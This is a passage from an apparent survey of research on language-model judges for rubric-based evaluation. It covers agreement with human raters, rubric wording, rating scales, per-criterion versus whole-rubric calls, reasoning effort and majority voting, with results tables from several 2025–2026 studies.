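| Akyürek and colleagues: law and finance | 0.61 (GPT-4.1), 0.60 (o4-mini), 0.54 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.59 |
| Luan and colleagues: financial reports | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Chen and colleagues: Chinese law | 0.59 | – |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*: accuracy | 0.79 (senior), 0.75 (junior) | 0.66 |
| The same study: empathy | 0.79 (senior), 0.74 (junior) | 0.65 |
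| The same study: completeness | 0.44 (senior), 0.47 (junior) | 0.57 |
| *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*: surgery | 0.85 | – |
| Williams and colleagues: 11 qualities, five levels | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The figures are best compared within each row, not between datasets. The last row uses quadratic-weighted kappa. Where both figures exist for law and finance, they come from individual pairs of raters, not pooled opinions.

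In Luan and colleagues' data, two analysts gave the same verdict 81.1% of the time, while a model and an analyst did so 84.8% of the time. The models may agree with analysts more than analysts agree with each other because the models make fewer mistakes. If all the errors were independent, which is a strong assumption, a single analyst would be right about 89% of the time and a single model about 94%. The analysts may also have interpreted a criterion differently, in which case neither was mistaken. The criteria were themselves written by language models, which may make them easier for other models to interpret.

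The expert–expert column shows low agreement for such carefully written criteria. Akyürek and colleagues asked for criteria that were true or false, covered one point each and contained everything needed to grade them. Independent experts approved 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But two experts applying them reached a kappa of only 0.59, so answering a yes-or-no criterion still takes judgement.

Model judges tend to appear more accurate when the question is narrower. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked a model's decisions on whether diagnoses were correct in 200 cases and agreed with 96.5% of them. Most of the disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "pneumonia" matched a diagnosis that left open a lung infection or a growing tumour. Because only one physician checked the decisions, there is no rate of agreement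 between physicians to compare with this figure.

### The study in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues obtained the worst results in the table, and their study also differs most from the tidy conditions of most benchmarks. Rwandan community health workers wrote requests for clinical advice, which five language models and local clinicians answered. Six other Rwandan clinicians then scored about 3,000 answers on 11 qualities, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information, possible harm, understanding of local context and potential for demographic bias. The scorers worked in two groups and discussed any scores that differed by more than one level.

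The judges got the same rubric and four examples of human scoring, and returned all 11 scores in one call. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a quality only if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 4 of the 11 qualities. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, passed on 3, GPT-5 on 2 (1 according to the paper's discussion), Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 scored too harshly on 8 qualities, and Gemini scored too leniently on 8.

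The test compares average scores, so it measures a judge's severity, and a judge could fail it simply because the data were inconclusive. The results therefore don't show that Claude was right on 4 qualities and wrong on 7. The agreement on individual answers is more worrying. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between clinicians, whose discussions should have raised their agreement.

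The clearest failure was on demographic bias. Nearly every judge gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw potential bias in some of them. A weighted combination of models came closer to the clinicians on some other qualities and passed for 5 of the 11 qualities, but it also failed on demographic bias.

The judges also scored answers in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The gap between each judge's average score and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, but shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. The clinicians had scored answers to different questions in the two languages, and to only 108 questions in Kinyarwanda, so some of these changes may come from the questions rather than the language.

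Williams and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's HealthBench, where, by their account, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. The two rubrics differ greatly. A HealthBench criterion might require a particular reply to name a medicine and its dose, and the judge answers yes or no. In the Rwandan study, the same point would be a small part of a 1-to-5 score for agreement with medical consensus. The studies also differ in their models, countries and tests of equivalence, so the form of the rubric may explain only part of the gap.

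### What makes a criterion hard to judge

In most of these results, judges do well on specific, checkable requirements and worse on criteria that involve broad qualities, local knowledge or evidence scattered through long records. Some parts of this pattern are better supported than others.

On average, judges apply specific criteria more accurately than broad ones in RuVerBench, where they do better on format than on logic. The contrast between HealthBench and the Rwanda study shows the same difference. But there are exceptions. The judge of eye-care answers agreed with the doctors as closely on empathy, a broad quality, as on accuracy. In RubricEval, the four judges averaged 81.1% on style and tone, above their overall average, and did worst on criteria about completing specified tasks.

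Many of the failures also involved criteria that required the judge to check everything. The eye-care judge did badly on completeness, which requires noticing what an answer leaves out. Gemini had to check every piece of evidence in a report against a range of years, and GPT-5.4 had to check every test. A judge can easily find one passage that supports a "yes" and stop looking for exceptions. This explanation is a guess from a handful of examples. The Rwandan results count against it to some extent, because most judges there were too lenient about irrelevant content but showed no such pattern on missing information.

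The evidence that a lack of local knowledge explains the judges' errors is limited. The judges in Rwanda missed demographic bias, but they did not fail in the same way when assessing understanding of the local context, which seems to need at least as much local knowledge. They had also received no Rwandan clinical guidelines, and Williams and colleagues think that supplying them might narrow the gap.

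The evidence is strongest for the effect of long records, because most judges lost far more accuracy on the coding records than the hired annotators did. Testing the same criterion and evidence in records of different lengths would show how much of the loss comes from length alone.

Most of these benchmarks also left out criteria that would have lowered the judges' measured accuracy. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria, and Pan and colleagues removed those on which their labelling models disagreed. Luan and colleagues went further and kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on it for each of ten reports, and 25.5% of 14,450 criteria passed. The pass rate is low mostly because the rule is strict. The judges were unanimous on about 85% of single verdicts in the validation sample, and if verdicts were independent, ten in a row would be unanimous only 19% of the time. A developer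 who runs a judge on a newly written rubric has not filtered its criteria in any of these ways.

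## How the wording of a rubric changes the verdict

If two careful people read a criterion differently, using a better judge model won't settle which reading is right. Benchmark builders can drop such a criterion, as Peng and colleagues did, but a developer who needs it has to rewrite it.

### Repairing a vague criterion

Take an invented criterion for a report on a country's economy: "The report uses the most up-to-date unemployment figures and explains any recent change."

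If a criterion combines two requirements, the judge must decide whether a report that meets only one of them should pass. Splitting the criterion gives each requirement its own verdict.

The requirement about figures needs a fixed reference. "Most up-to-date" means something different each month, and a judge that sees only the report can't look up the latest release. A usable version states the answer: "The report gives the unemployment rate for March 2026 as 4.3%, the figure in the statistics office's release of 17 April 2026." This criterion goes out of date, though, because a later report with a correct April figure would fail it. Someone has to update the criterion or specify the date in the task too.

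The requirement about explanations needs a condition, because the original doesn't cover a month in which nothing changed. It could read, "If the report says that the rate has changed since the previous month, it names at least one cause. If it reports no change, answer 'not applicable'." Without the last sentence, one judge might pass a report with no change to explain and another might fail it.

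Two examples show how to apply the criterion. "The rate rose to 4.3% after building firms cut jobs" meets it, but "The rate rose to 4.3%, continuing a worrying trend" doesn't, because it describes the change without giving a cause.

The evidence for these repairs is uneven. Han and Kim cite work by Huynh and colleagues (2026) in which examples and added context tended to raise agreement between judges and people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. Splitting a rubric into parts has less support. When Han and Kim presented a rubric for news summaries as a list of smaller parts, the judges' rank correlation with experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, a drop that could be due to chance. But the judges still gave one overall score for each quality, so this doesn't test separate verdicts on each part.

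Judges can misapply criteria that are worded negatively. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, two judges passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the reply should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. It would be safer to ask the judge whether the reply requests more information and have a program reverse the answer.

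### Knowing what belongs in a rubric

Careful wording can't help if the rubric leaves out the requirement that matters. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated applying a rubric from knowing what should be in it. Their benchmark has 1,147 instructions, each with two responses and a label showing which one people preferred. For each instruction, two annotators independently drafted yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts into one rubric.

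People and a Gemini judge compared the responses in 100 randomly sampled pairs and judged which was better, once with a human-written rubric and once with a rubric written by Gemini. Random guessing would pick the better response 50% of the time.

| Who chose | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

When Gemini's rubric replaced the human one, people's scores fell by 31 points and Gemini's by 29. People scored only 9 points higher than Gemini with the human rubric and 7 points higher with Gemini's. So Gemini could apply a good rubric fairly well but couldn't write one. On 100 pairs, chance could explain much of a 9-point gap but not a 30-point one.

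Tests of seven judges on the full benchmark gave the same result.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

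Some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing because Zhang and colleagues looked for misleading pairs of responses, such as ones where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident.

The model often took the user's instructions too literally when it wrote a rubric. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that made up a rate of 3%. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric required the response to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric rewarded a response that claimed to have done it.

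Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria that human annotators wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria the methods produced matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which is too harsh because they counted any criterion broader than its human counterpart as unmatched, and some of the others may have been sensible requirements that the annotators left out.

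More computation didn't help Gemini 3 Flash. It stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, and two rounds of revision moved it from 58.0% to 58.2%. It reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics is probably smaller in ordinary use, partly because Zhang and colleagues selected hard cases. The instructions for writing the rubrics may also explain some of it. The best model-written rubrics came from a prompt for a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives", with nothing about requests that might be impossible, incomplete or harmful. On safety questions, where the right response is often a refusal, judges were right 25% to 39% of the time with model-written rubrics and 89% to 95% with human-written ones. Adding guidance to the prompt on when to refuse might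 recover much of that lost accuracy.

Judges sometimes did not follow a rubric's priorities, even when a human had written it. One judge noted that a response lacked the complete code that the rubric required, then chose that response for its better explanation. A developer can prevent this by marking which criteria are compulsory and having a program combine the verdicts.

### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

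Later work has tried to improve rubrics with varying amounts of human help. According to Han and Kim, *PReMISE* (2026) repairs rubrics using people's choices between pairs of answers, while *CalibratedRubric* (2026) discards criteria on which judges disagree and reports better agreement with human labels. Han and Kim kept such criteria and had a model rewrite them without human labels.

The researchers used rubrics for news summaries, medical replies from HealthBench and chatbot conversations. A model split the rubrics into parts, except HealthBench's, which already had 34 separate criteria. Five judges from three companies applied each part to a small sample, and the researchers ranked the parts by how often pairs of judges disagreed.

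Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most contested parts of each rubric, up to half of the parts and never more than five. The researchers gave it the items on which the judges had split and the judges' reasons. Where the sample contained both items that every judge passed and items that every judge failed, the researchers attached some as examples. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other parts in the same way.

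| News summaries | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested parts rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other parts rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The middle column is Krippendorff's alpha and the last is a rank correlation. Rewriting other parts of the rubric had almost no effect on the judges' agreement with each other, so the procedure found wording that the judges read differently. The judges agreed with experts slightly more when using the control rubric than when using the targeted rewrite, though the difference is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

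Rewording a rubric can make judges agree on the wrong reading. Suppose a rubric says that a summary should include only important information, and some judges fail a summary for a single minor detail while others allow it. Rewriting the rubric to forbid all minor details will make the judges agree. But if the experts had allowed one, the lenient judges were right before the rewrite and are now wrong like the rest.

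The other two datasets showed no reliable change in either kind of agreement. The HealthBench result is weak evidence, because the researchers rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, which accounted for 15% of the verdicts. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear wording, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what it should mean.

### Levels and scales

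A rubric also sets which labels a judge can give. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, graded students' short answers to science questions. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Lucky matches are less likely with five labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge most often confused "correct" with "partially correct". The five labels included "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so they didn't form a single scale, and the result may not apply to rubrics that use one.

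Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested numerical scales by combining ten models, four scales and three levels of prompt detail into 120 judge designs. Each design rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity on a scale of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. They then converted the scores to the 1-to-7 scale that their human raters had used.

Changing only the rating scale shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by a mean of 0.19 points and by as much as 0.93, about 15% of the range. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of this. A harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, but 0 looks like the natural score for something neutral, and 0 converts to a 4, the middle of the range. Judges using this scale overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. When this scale was excluded, the choice of scale made a difference of only 0.07 points. For sentiment, which does have a neutral midpoint, the average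 shift was only 0.06 points with all four scales included.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that finer scales did slightly better. The judges' average offset from people was 0.08 points on the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales, compared with 0.15 on the two coarser ones. But most of this advantage may come from one badly chosen coarse scale, −3 to 3. Without that scale's toxicity ratings, the average for the coarser scales drops to about 0.1.

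Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models' scores agreed most closely with people's on a 0-to-5 scale. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six benchmarks on each of three scales. The researchers compared the two groups' average scores with an intraclass correlation, which measures agreement in the scores themselves as well as in their order. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

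These results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0-to-5 scale, so their experiment compares ranges rather than coarse and fine scoring. Their human raters also scored everything again on each scale, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every judge with one set of human ratings. Some of the weakness of the 0-to-10 scale may therefore come from the human raters, who agreed with one another least on it. Li and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-4o, with reasoning switched off.

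Neither experiment establishes a best scale for general use. The 0 to 5 scale led the 0 to 100 scale by only 0.013, and 0 to 100 did better on one of the six benchmarks, a test of sentence similarity. The best scale can also depend on the model. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment test, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of ten judges on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0 to 100.

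Scores from different scales aren't interchangeable, even after conversion. Li and colleagues compared each model's scores for the same item across scales. The average correlation was about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended chat answers, where Mistral-7B's was 0.48. A judge that has passed a test on one scale should be retested if the developer changes the scale.

### Strict and flexible instructions

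The instructions that accompany a criterion can change which mistakes a judge makes without changing how many it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff showed this by testing 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three prompts and two reasoning settings, on matching exam answers to a known solution. The shortest prompt gave only the task, while the longest added detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and a larger set of examples.

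Accuracy was nearly the same with every prompt, but leniency, the share of errors in which the judge wrongly passed an answer, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Leniency fell for nine of the ten models.

A change in a judge's leniency can change a benchmark score even if its accuracy stays the same. A judge with the average accuracy of 96.5% makes 21 mistakes on the 600 answers. At the higher leniency, it wrongly passes 17 answers and wrongly fails 4, so the model under test gets credit for 13 answers too many. At the lower leniency, it wrongly passes 11 and wrongly fails 10, so the total is only 1 too high. The longer prompt would therefore lower the measured score by two percentage points and bring it closer to the true score.

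Longer prompts improved toxicity ratings. The judges' average offset from people's ratings fell from 0.21 points with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest, largely because the longer prompt explained what each level meant, which reduced the problem with the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, which the judges already rated well, extra detail barely changed how well they agreed with people.

Peng and colleagues tried a smaller change, adding a few sentences to the end of their usual prompt. They instructed the judge either to pass work only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely (the strict version) or to accept equivalent wording (the flexible version). On research reports, neither version changed any of the six judges' balanced accuracy by more than 4 points, but the changes were larger on coding records. The table lists the judges from strongest to weakest on the coding task.

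| Judge | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest models fit this pattern, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, had the second-largest change under the strict prompt. Strict instructions may instead help judges that are too lenient and harm those that are already strict, though the balanced accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

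The exact figures also depend on very few criteria, because Peng and colleagues ran this test on only a fifth of their data. One changed verdict on an unmet criterion in the smallest coding categories could move the overall score by about 4 points. Repeated runs with the same prompt typically varied by about a point or less, so the added sentences almost certainly changed verdicts, but the gains or losses may well differ in size on other work.

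### Matching human score boundaries

Human-scored examples can show where one score level ends and the next begins when a written rubric doesn't. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a method called RULERS on this idea in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. A model first turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, which stays fixed for every piece of work. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the evidence where it can.

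Next, a statistical model learns from 200 human-scored examples how to combine the judge's answers into one number. The last step converts that number to the human scale by rank. For example, if the number is higher than 30% of the numbers for the 200 examples, the work gets the score at the 30th percentile of the human scores. This corrects for a judge that is too harsh or that bunches its scores in the middle.

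Hong and colleagues also applied the statistical steps to scores that the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave directly from the original rubric. This shows the effect of calibration without the checklist. The figures are quadratic-weighted kappa values.

| Work scored | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
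| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone accounts for about a third of the improvement on both kinds of essay. On summaries, RULERS's lead over calibrated direct scores is small enough to be due to chance, and with only 100 examples RULERS did worse.

Fixing the checklist in advance seems to matter less than the name RULERS suggests. When the judge reinterpreted the original rubric each time, the kappa on argumentative essays fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. Dropping the cited evidence also lowered it to 0.68, and dropping the conversion by rank lowered it to 0.66. All three are well above the 0.54 for calibrated direct scores.

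A likely reason is that RULERS gives the statistical model separate scores for several qualities of each essay, so it can learn how heavily human raters weigh each one. A single direct score doesn't contain that information, and the written rubric may not either. The weights and boundaries are specific to one rubric and one group of raters, so a developer who changes either may need new human-scored examples.

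## Separate calls, reasoning and repeated votes

After choosing a judge and a rubric, a developer has to decide whether to send each criterion in a separate call, how much the judge should reason, and how many times to repeat the judgment. All three choices affect cost, but their effect on accuracy depends heavily on the work being judged.

### One criterion per call or the whole list

Per-criterion judging sends the work again with every criterion. With four criteria, the judge reads a 49,400-token coding record four times, or about 198,000 tokens in total. But in each call it only has to look for evidence on one requirement. Separate calls should also reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. Psychologists described this effect in human raters as early as 1920, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite it as a reason to judge criteria separately.

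Pan and colleagues found that separate calls gave much higher balanced accuracy than combined calls. They tested two models on a sample of RubricEval, with and without a written rationale before the verdict.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, no rationale | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole rubric, rationale first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Separate calls, no rationale | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| Separate calls, rationale first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

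With a rationale, separate calls were 7.5 points better for Qwen2.5-32B and 11.7 points better for GPT-4.1.

The test is biased towards separate calls, though, because its easy items are those on which four models, including GPT-4.1, agreed only when they judged the criteria one at a time. On these items, separate calls raised GPT-4.1's score by 16.0 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 10.8. On hard items, where the four models had disagreed whether they judged the criteria separately or together, the gains were only 4.2 and 5.2 points. The smaller figures are probably closer to the real effect, but neither model scored above 64% on the hard items, which left little room for judging the criteria together to lower the scores.

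Judging several criteria together lowered accuracy far more on long coding records. Peng and colleagues tested six judges on a fifth of their data, with reasoning on and up to five criteria in each call. The table shows how balanced accuracy changed for five of these judges compared with separate calls.

| Criteria per call | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Seed 2.0 Pro |
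|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.9 | −20.0 | −9.5 | −8.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −19.3 | −25.6 | +6.6 | −27.8 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −23.0 | −31.3 | −15.4 | −26.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −35.4 | −19.7 | −21.7 | −31.6 | −25.8 |

GLM-5.1 had scored 80.8% on the full set of coding records. If it started near that level here, judging five criteria per call lowered its score below the 50% expected from guessing.

The sample was small, with only about 29 unmet criteria if it had the same mix as the full set. The small size may explain odd results such as GPT-OSS-120B's gain with three criteria, but not the overall pattern. If a judge stayed equally accurate on met criteria, a 30-point loss would mean about 17 more wrong verdicts on the 29 unmet criteria.

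Some of the loss may come from the format of the replies. A batched reply has to match each verdict to the right criterion. When a program couldn't read a reply even after corrections, the researchers assigned random verdicts, so one unreadable reply to a batch of five would make all five verdicts random.

The same judges lost much less on research reports. Their scores changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points with four criteria per call, and the largest loss at any batch size was 6.5 points.

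Rao and Callison-Burch found almost no overall difference on shorter work between judging the whole rubric at once and judging each criterion in a separate call. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine datasets with about five criteria for each piece of work. Across all nine, judging the whole rubric at once raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek.

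Luna's and Gemini's gains came from the English learners' essays, where each improved by about 6 points. On the other eight datasets together, both did less than a point worse with whole rubrics, which could be chance. Even on the essays, the effect varied by criterion. Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

Switching Luna from separate calls to whole rubrics changed its verdict on 24% of criteria, while simply repeating the whole-rubric calls changed about 14%. Accuracy stayed similar because the switch corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong.

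Separate calls took about five times as many requests as whole-rubric judging, but they did not cost five times as much. Whole-rubric judging was only about 45% cheaper for Luna and Gemini and 18% cheaper for DeepSeek. One reason is that providers often charge less for the opening of a prompt when they have recently processed the same text. About 80% of the tokens in Luna's separate prompts qualified for this discount.

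Length most likely explains why batching hurt so much on coding records and so little elsewhere. The longest piece of work in Rao and Callison-Burch's seven datasets with ordinal criteria had 1,114 words. The research reports were several times longer, and the coding records were longer still. Peng and colleagues used 2026 models with reasoning on, so old models or a lack of reasoning can't explain the losses on coding. The coding records also have a more complicated structure than the reports, which may matter as much as their length.

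The gap that Pan and colleagues found may come from their older models, from 2024 and early 2025, or from how they selected the items. Length doesn't explain it, because they tested chat replies. Reasoning doesn't either, since the gap was almost the same with and without a rationale. The number of criteria is also an unlikely cause, because their source rubrics averaged about five, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's data. Running newer models both ways on the hard items would help separate the effect of model age from that of item selection.

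Judging the whole rubric in one call is therefore a reasonable way to save money when the work is short and the judge is a current model. The evidence strongly favours separate calls for long agent records.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, might seem to contradict this advice. It compared five grading methods on four tasks, including argumentative essays and long biology answers. Giving the judge a single rubric worked best, reducing the average distance from expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. In several cases this method matched non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

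However, the breakdown method included a prompt for generating the smaller criteria. Its poor results may come from those new criteria, so they are weak evidence about sending an existing list in separate calls. Two other methods, in which a model refined the rubric or a program searched for a better prompt, also did badly. Dev and colleagues found that these two methods often added noise or fitted the quirks of artificial examples. A simple list of items showed some promise for small models and long rubrics, but no consistent advantage.

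### Reasoning before the verdict

A developer can let reasoning influence the verdict by asking the model to write a rationale first or by turning on its built-in reasoning. Both cost more because the model generates more text.

In Pan and colleagues' test, a rationale raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points, whether the judge saw one criterion or the whole rubric. GPT-4.1 helped set the labels, which may explain some of its gain, but Qwen2.5-32B gained more without having helped set them.

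Having judges write a rationale and grade each criterion in a separate call also brought different judges' scores closer together. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same replies from a small model. When the judges gave no rationale and graded the whole rubric in one call, GPT-4o marked 80% of the criteria as met and GPT-5.1 only 55%. With both changes, the three judges' pass rates ranged from 62% to 74%. A benchmark score would then depend less on the choice of judge, though it could still be wrong.

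Built-in reasoning can matter much more for one model than for another. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had judges check several replies to the same instruction against a list of criteria. They ranked the replies by the share of criteria each met and compared this ranking with human verdicts, using Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.42 means that the judge puts 71% of pairs in the right order, and 0.28 means 64%.

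Switching off reasoning lowered GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.284, but Qwen-3-32B's fell only from 0.285 to 0.253. Most of GLM-4.6's lead over Qwen-3-32B therefore depended on reasoning. Even with reasoning, GLM-4.6 was far below the human reference of 0.755.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller Qwen3 models on choosing the better of two answers, rather than on checking a criterion. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 79% to 90% and took about 1.8 times as much computation. Accuracy rose by about 19 points each on difficult chat questions and reasoning problems, but by only 1 point on ordinary chat, where the model was already right 95% of the time.

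On safety questions, a written rubric helped more than reasoning. One model scored 84% with neither, 88% with reasoning and 95% with a rubric. The rubric also took less computation than reasoning, about a quarter more than the basic prompt. Whether a refusal is correct depends on a policy, and a model can't work out the details of a policy it hasn't seen. The rubric didn't help the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and stayed below 50%.

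Once a judge reasons, more reasoning seems to add little on short tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort in their test of matching exam answers to a known solution. Accuracy differed by 0.1 points on average, and by 0.3 points on the 47 most disputed items, whose labels came from people rather than from the judges' majority.

Low effort might do more harm when the judge has no correct answer to compare with, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that extra effort has limited value in that case too. They compared high effort with each judge's default setting, which was medium for Luna and Gemini. No judge's overall accuracy across the nine datasets changed by more than 0.5 points. The only clear gain on a single dataset was Gemini's 2.5 points on the English learners' essays. High effort cost 25% more than medium effort for Luna, 33% more for DeepSeek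 and 108% more for Gemini.

These results support trying a lower effort setting, but they don't show that a current judge can do without reasoning. The experiments that switched reasoning off used models from 2024 and 2025, while the 2026 comparisons left it on. They also used fairly short texts. On long coding records, a judge may need more reasoning to connect an early request with a tool's output much later.

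### Asking the same judge again

A model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical whole-rubric calls, 7% to 14% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. A developer can reduce this variation by repeating the call several times and taking the majority verdict.

In theory, the benefit is large. Suppose a judge has a probability *p* of being right on every criterion, and its errors in different calls are independent. A majority of three is right if all three verdicts are right or exactly two are:

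accuracy with three votes = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge is right 80% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of three votes is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. Five votes would give 94.2% and nine would give 98.0%.

A real judge is more likely to be right on some criteria than on others. For example, a judge could always be right on half of the criteria, always wrong on a tenth, and right 75% of the time on the other 40%. Its overall accuracy would also be 80%, but repeated votes could only help with the last group.

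| Votes | Same chance on every criterion | Mixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 88.0% |

The second judge's accuracy can't rise above 90%, however many votes it casts. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a judge has a 25% chance of being right on a criterion, a majority of three votes is right only 16% of the time.

Peng and colleagues found that majority voting made GPT-OSS-120B less accurate on the criteria it usually misjudged. They ran the judge nine times on coding records and divided the criteria by whether it was right in most of the runs. On the 80.2% of criteria it usually judged correctly, a majority of seven verdicts was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of seven only 2.4%.

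The table shows the change in balanced accuracy on coding records, compared with one vote.

| Votes | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Seed 2.0 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.1 | +2.3 | +0.6 | +3.3 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| 5 | +1.6 | +3.0 | −0.1 | +4.3 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| 7 | +2.1 | +3.0 | −1.3 | +4.5 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| 9 | +2.8 | +2.7 | −3.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 | +2.9 |

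The average gain was 1.6 points with three votes, 1.9 with five and 1.6 with nine. On research reports, three votes added only 0.4 points on average, and nine added 0.7. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes. For reports, even three votes are hard to justify unless the calls are very cheap.

Wen and colleagues found a similar limit to the benefit of repeated votes. GLM-4.6's correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.422 to 0.460 with three votes and 0.484 with five, with no further gain after that. Qwen-3-32B's rose from 0.285 to 0.298 with three votes and did not improve with more. The paper places the limit at seven votes, but its figures for checking criteria show no improvement beyond five.

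Reasoning was a better use of computation than repeated votes in both studies that tested them. Five votes raised GLM-4.6's correlation by 0.062, less than half of the 0.138 it gained from reasoning. In the experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, combining several answers from the 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning took three times the computation and raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points, while reasoning raised it by 10.5 points with less computation.

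A judge can also be consistent and often wrong. Perplexity's Decider gave identical verdicts when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a tenth of its requests a few minutes later, so a majority vote over repeated calls would have changed nothing. But only about half of its scores for English learners' essays matched the human scores. Votes from different models can correct some of these errors if the models don't share them.

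Where voting helps, a developer can skip the third call whenever the first two verdicts match, since it can't change the majority. If the first two differ 7% to 14% of the time, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's repeated calls, a majority of three averages about 2.1 calls.

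## How accuracy changes with model size

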